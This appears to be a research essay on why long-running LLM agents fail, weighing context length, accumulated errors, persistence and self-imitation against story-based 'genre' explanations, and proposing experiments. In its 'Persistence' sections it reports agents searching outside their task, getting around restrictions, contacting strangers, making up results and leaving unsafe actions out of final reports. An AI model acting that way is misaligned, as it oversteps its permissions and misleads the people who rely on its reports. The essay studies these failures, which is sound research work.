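The accounts imply different remedies, so testing remedies is a good way to compare them. Sinha and colleagues found that, on their addition task, showing the model Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns let it keep going considerably longer, while taking a majority vote over several answers barely helped. Asking models to check their own work didn't fully remove the effect of past errors, and it used up the context faster.

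Shortening the history removes both length and old mistakes, so its success equally supports the account that length causes the breakdown and the account that old mistakes do. It also works partly because a running total depends only on the previous turn. It may not work as well for a vending agent, which needs a record of what it ordered last week.

A long context might also cause an agent to lose track. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written count that they read back at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text harmed the count far more than the processing of the current item. If the same is true of vending agents, the first sign of a cluttered context would be a wrong stock record, and context length and loss of track would be two stages of the same failure.

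### Persistence without much drama

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks like summarizing a file and simulated a harmless error like a missing file. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent did something unsafe of at least medium severity, such as searching outside its task, trying to get around a restriction, contacting a stranger or reporting a false result. Jha and colleagues call these runs meltdowns, but many are not breakdowns, because the agent was still pursuing its task.

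The errors clearly mattered, because in 406 successful runs without a simulated error, the same procedure found one unsafe action of medium severity and none of high severity. The share of runs with unsafe behavior also varied with the kind of error, from 10.6% when a piece of software was missing to 91.7% when a website limited the agent's requests.

Rewording the user's request changed the share by only 3 to 17 percentage points. Most errors had about 60 runs per wording, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of 6 to 9 points. Only the 17-point gap, for a protected file, stands out. This suggests that the facts matter more than the wording, but every version was a calm, ordinary request, so the comparison doesn't show what an alarmed message would do.

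An explanation based on persistence fits these runs better than one based on drama. Agents took two to three times as many steps when they met an error, and runs with unsafe behavior were longer on average than other runs with errors. In the published excerpts, the agents mostly write like programmers working through a list of possible fixes. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, stopped and noted the problem, but it got around the restriction after a feature that keeps the agent working toward a goal prompted it to continue. *Vending-Bench* also sent stalled agents an automatic reminder to continue, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded with a crime report and a decree it attributed to the universe.

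The evidence for persistence has weaknesses. A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do something unsafe, so the extra length may not reflect special determination. In a pilot study with 40 runs in each condition, the feature that keeps agents working raised the number of unsafe actions from 39 to 52, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

When a web page was missing, unsafe runs in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, took 94% fewer steps on average than its runs without errors. The researchers recorded 80 false or unsupported claims in 120 of these Codex runs. Making up a result after a few steps is closer to giving up than to trying too hard.

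Jha and colleagues didn't measure tone. They built their categories by looking for risks to security, privacy, safety and honesty, so their counts would leave out an agent that despaired without doing harm. The agents' final reports wouldn't have revealed much either, since they omitted about half of the unsafe actions.

Their results also show that the same model, GPT-5, behaved differently depending on the program that ran it. Codex produced 85.5% of the false claims, while a program called HAL produced 57.8% of the contacts with third parties. Differences in training text can't explain this, because the model was the same. A defender of the genre claim could say that each program's instructions resemble a different kind of document, but would have to name those kinds before seeing the results.

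If persistence is the problem, limiting the number of steps should help. Stopping every agent after ten steps would have prevented the unsafe behavior in 20% of the runs where it occurred, but would also have cut short 11% of the successful ordinary runs. A three-step limit would have prevented it in 70% of those runs and cut short about half of the successful ordinary ones.

### Escalation in numbers

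A run can escalate with hardly any story material. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple resource problems, with ten trials of 100 steps for each. In one problem, the model had to keep two internal measures near their targets by choosing how much of each of two resources to consume. Its instructions were to reply with two numbers.

In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, then 25. Apart from a few interruptions, it went on adding five until it reached 325 units at step 99. The second measure was then almost 11,000 above its target. (It was already 287 above the target at step 28, so something had gone wrong before the steady increase began.)

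In another problem, Haiku had to divide 10 units between two goals at each step. The reward for each goal grew more slowly as its total rose, so a balanced division was best. In one trial, Haiku gave the first goal 5 units, then 6, 7, 8 and 9. By step 11 it was giving that goal all 10, and it continued to do so until the end.

These failures came long before the context was full and involved no threats or despair. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that they may occur because a model imitates its own recent actions (self-imitation drift) or falls back on maximizing a single quantity. They also suggest that long repetition puts a model into a state like human stress or boredom, perhaps learned from its training text. Only this last idea is close to a narrative explanation.

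*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, adds that a tendency to continue past patterns can itself produce escalation. This might explain Haiku's emails too. Deadlines that shrink from thirty days to one second form a series, like 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, and a model could continue the series without estimating a genre.

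Researchers could test the pattern-copying explanation by giving an agent a record in which it has sent a supplier thank-you payments of $5, $10 and $15. If the explanation is right, the agent should offer $20 next, even though nothing in the record resembles a crisis. If the agent escalates only in disputes, that would be evidence against the explanation.

Someone could still fit a story to these numbers, but the explanation would come after the results. A model that consumes more and more might be playing the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that pursues one trivial goal without limit. The paperclip maximizer is famous in writing about AI, and the instructions in *BioBlue* describe the model as "an agent living in a simulation". These trials would fall under "none of these" on a closed list of genres drawn up for business agents.

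Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish selected excerpts from their experiments without overall failure rates, and some trials went well to the end. In the problem with two goals, adding a sentence saying that balance was beneficial notably improved performance, so the models may have failed partly because they misunderstood the task.

### A vending machine without the fee

The daily fee is an obvious source of pressure in *Vending-Bench*. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini five times without the usual $2 fee, and sales didn't increase. The agent seemed to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day, which they attribute to the lack of pressure.

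This counts against the idea that financial bad news drives the failures, but it doesn't refute it. The researchers counted sales, not crises, so the runs may have had fewer crises without making more sales. Deliveries could also still go wrong. An agent that pays no fee can't go bankrupt while idle, so the design allows longer waits.

Raising the fee to $5 ended every run before day 100, but this follows mostly from arithmetic. The starting $500 covers 100 days of fees only if the agent neither buys nor sells anything.

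An agent can evidently stop working without a threat to its survival. Repeated waiting fits self-imitation better than a crisis story, although five erratic runs of one old model are weak evidence for either. The fee may have mattered more for what failing agents wrote, since the $2 charge was what Sonnet reported to the FBI.

### Errors and wording together

Both kinds of account could be right about the same run. An agent might make a mistake about a delivery, falsely conclude that it has been wronged, and then write in the language of the demand letters in its training text. Genre would then affect what the agent writes but not whether it fails.

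Alarmed wording that results from one error could also cause another. For example, an agent that has called its supplier a thief may read the supplier's next email as an excuse and overlook the delivery date in it.

To separate these possibilities, researchers should vary the wording and the error independently. Changing the wording while the error stays fixed is close to the two-by-two experiment, but this test should also count the agent's later factual mistakes, such as wrong statements about its stock. To vary the error alone, researchers could give every agent the same alarmed notice about a late delivery, with a delay of two hours in some runs and twenty days in others.

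| Account | Same delay, flat or alarmed notice | Same alarmed notice, short or long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cause the failure, genre shapes the prose | Alarm changes the tone but not the number of later mistakes | The long delay causes more failures |
| Alarmed wording causes the failure | Alarm leads to more mistakes and failures | About equally many failures |
| Both contribute | Alarm leads to more mistakes and failures | The long delay causes more failures |

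Sofroniew and colleagues ran something like the second half on a very small scale. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. The model's internal pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose became dangerous. Changing the facts can therefore strengthen this pattern even when the wording hardly changes. A vending experiment that controlled only the tone of the notices would miss this effect, so researchers should also measure such patterns where they can.

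If both causes matter, it may be impossible to say how much of the failure rate is due to each. In the invented figures for the genre claim in the two-by-two experiment, 5% of runs fail with neither cause, 15% with alarmed wording alone, 20% with a delivery error alone and 40% with both. Wording alone adds 10 points and the error alone adds 15, so if the effects added, 30% of runs would fail with both. The 40% figure is higher, so by this standard the causes reinforce each other. But wording alone also triples the rate and the error alone quadruples it, so if the effects multiplied, 60% would fail with both, and 40% is lower than that. Anyone who claims that errors and alarmed wording reinforce each other has to choose one of these standards in advance.

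### When a higher-level description adds something

Even if errors start every breakdown, it may be useful to describe an agent in terms of characters or stories. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts, and in the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. In the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can expect it to capture an undefended queen without knowing anything about its code. Dennett thought the intentional stance was justified when it predicted behavior reliably, so the player needn't first settle whether the computer has beliefs like a person's.

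From this stance, Haiku believes that its supplier kept its money, and it wants the money back. Someone who knows only this can predict that Haiku will make more demands, be reluctant to order from that supplier again, and change its tone if it sees proof of delivery. These predictions go beyond the emails that suggested the description, so the description adds something. But it doesn't predict the one-second deadline, because giving the supplier no time to pay doesn't make a refund more likely.

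"The run became a legal drama" would add to the explanation if it predicted something the agent's false belief doesn't, such as the threats continuing after the agent has seen and acknowledged the proof of delivery. Calling the threats a legal drama after reading them only renames the outcome.

A description can also predict behavior well and be wrong about what goes on inside the system. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguishes models of how a mechanism could produce a behavior from models of how the actual mechanism does it. One of his examples is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical signals of nerve cells. The equations fit the signals very well and suggested that particles in the cell membrane move to let ions through. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the good fit was no evidence for this mechanism. Later researchers had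 to discover the actual channels.

The mixture of genres is so far only a possible mechanism for a run's slide into crisis, since a model that continues its own escalating series could produce the same slide. To show that the mixture is the actual mechanism, researchers would have to find an estimate of genre in the model's activity and show that changing that estimate changes the agent's next action.

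Sofroniew and colleagues have come closer to this with emotions, because they use "desperate" to name a pattern they can measure and strengthen. They got similar results when they derived such patterns from dialogues instead of short stories. Their work supports using a psychological word for part of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism depends on stories.

Error-based accounts aren't necessarily mechanisms in Craver's sense either. A formula for compounding errors can give the share of runs that will contain a mistake, but it doesn't describe what inside the model led it to treat an expected delivery as a completed one.
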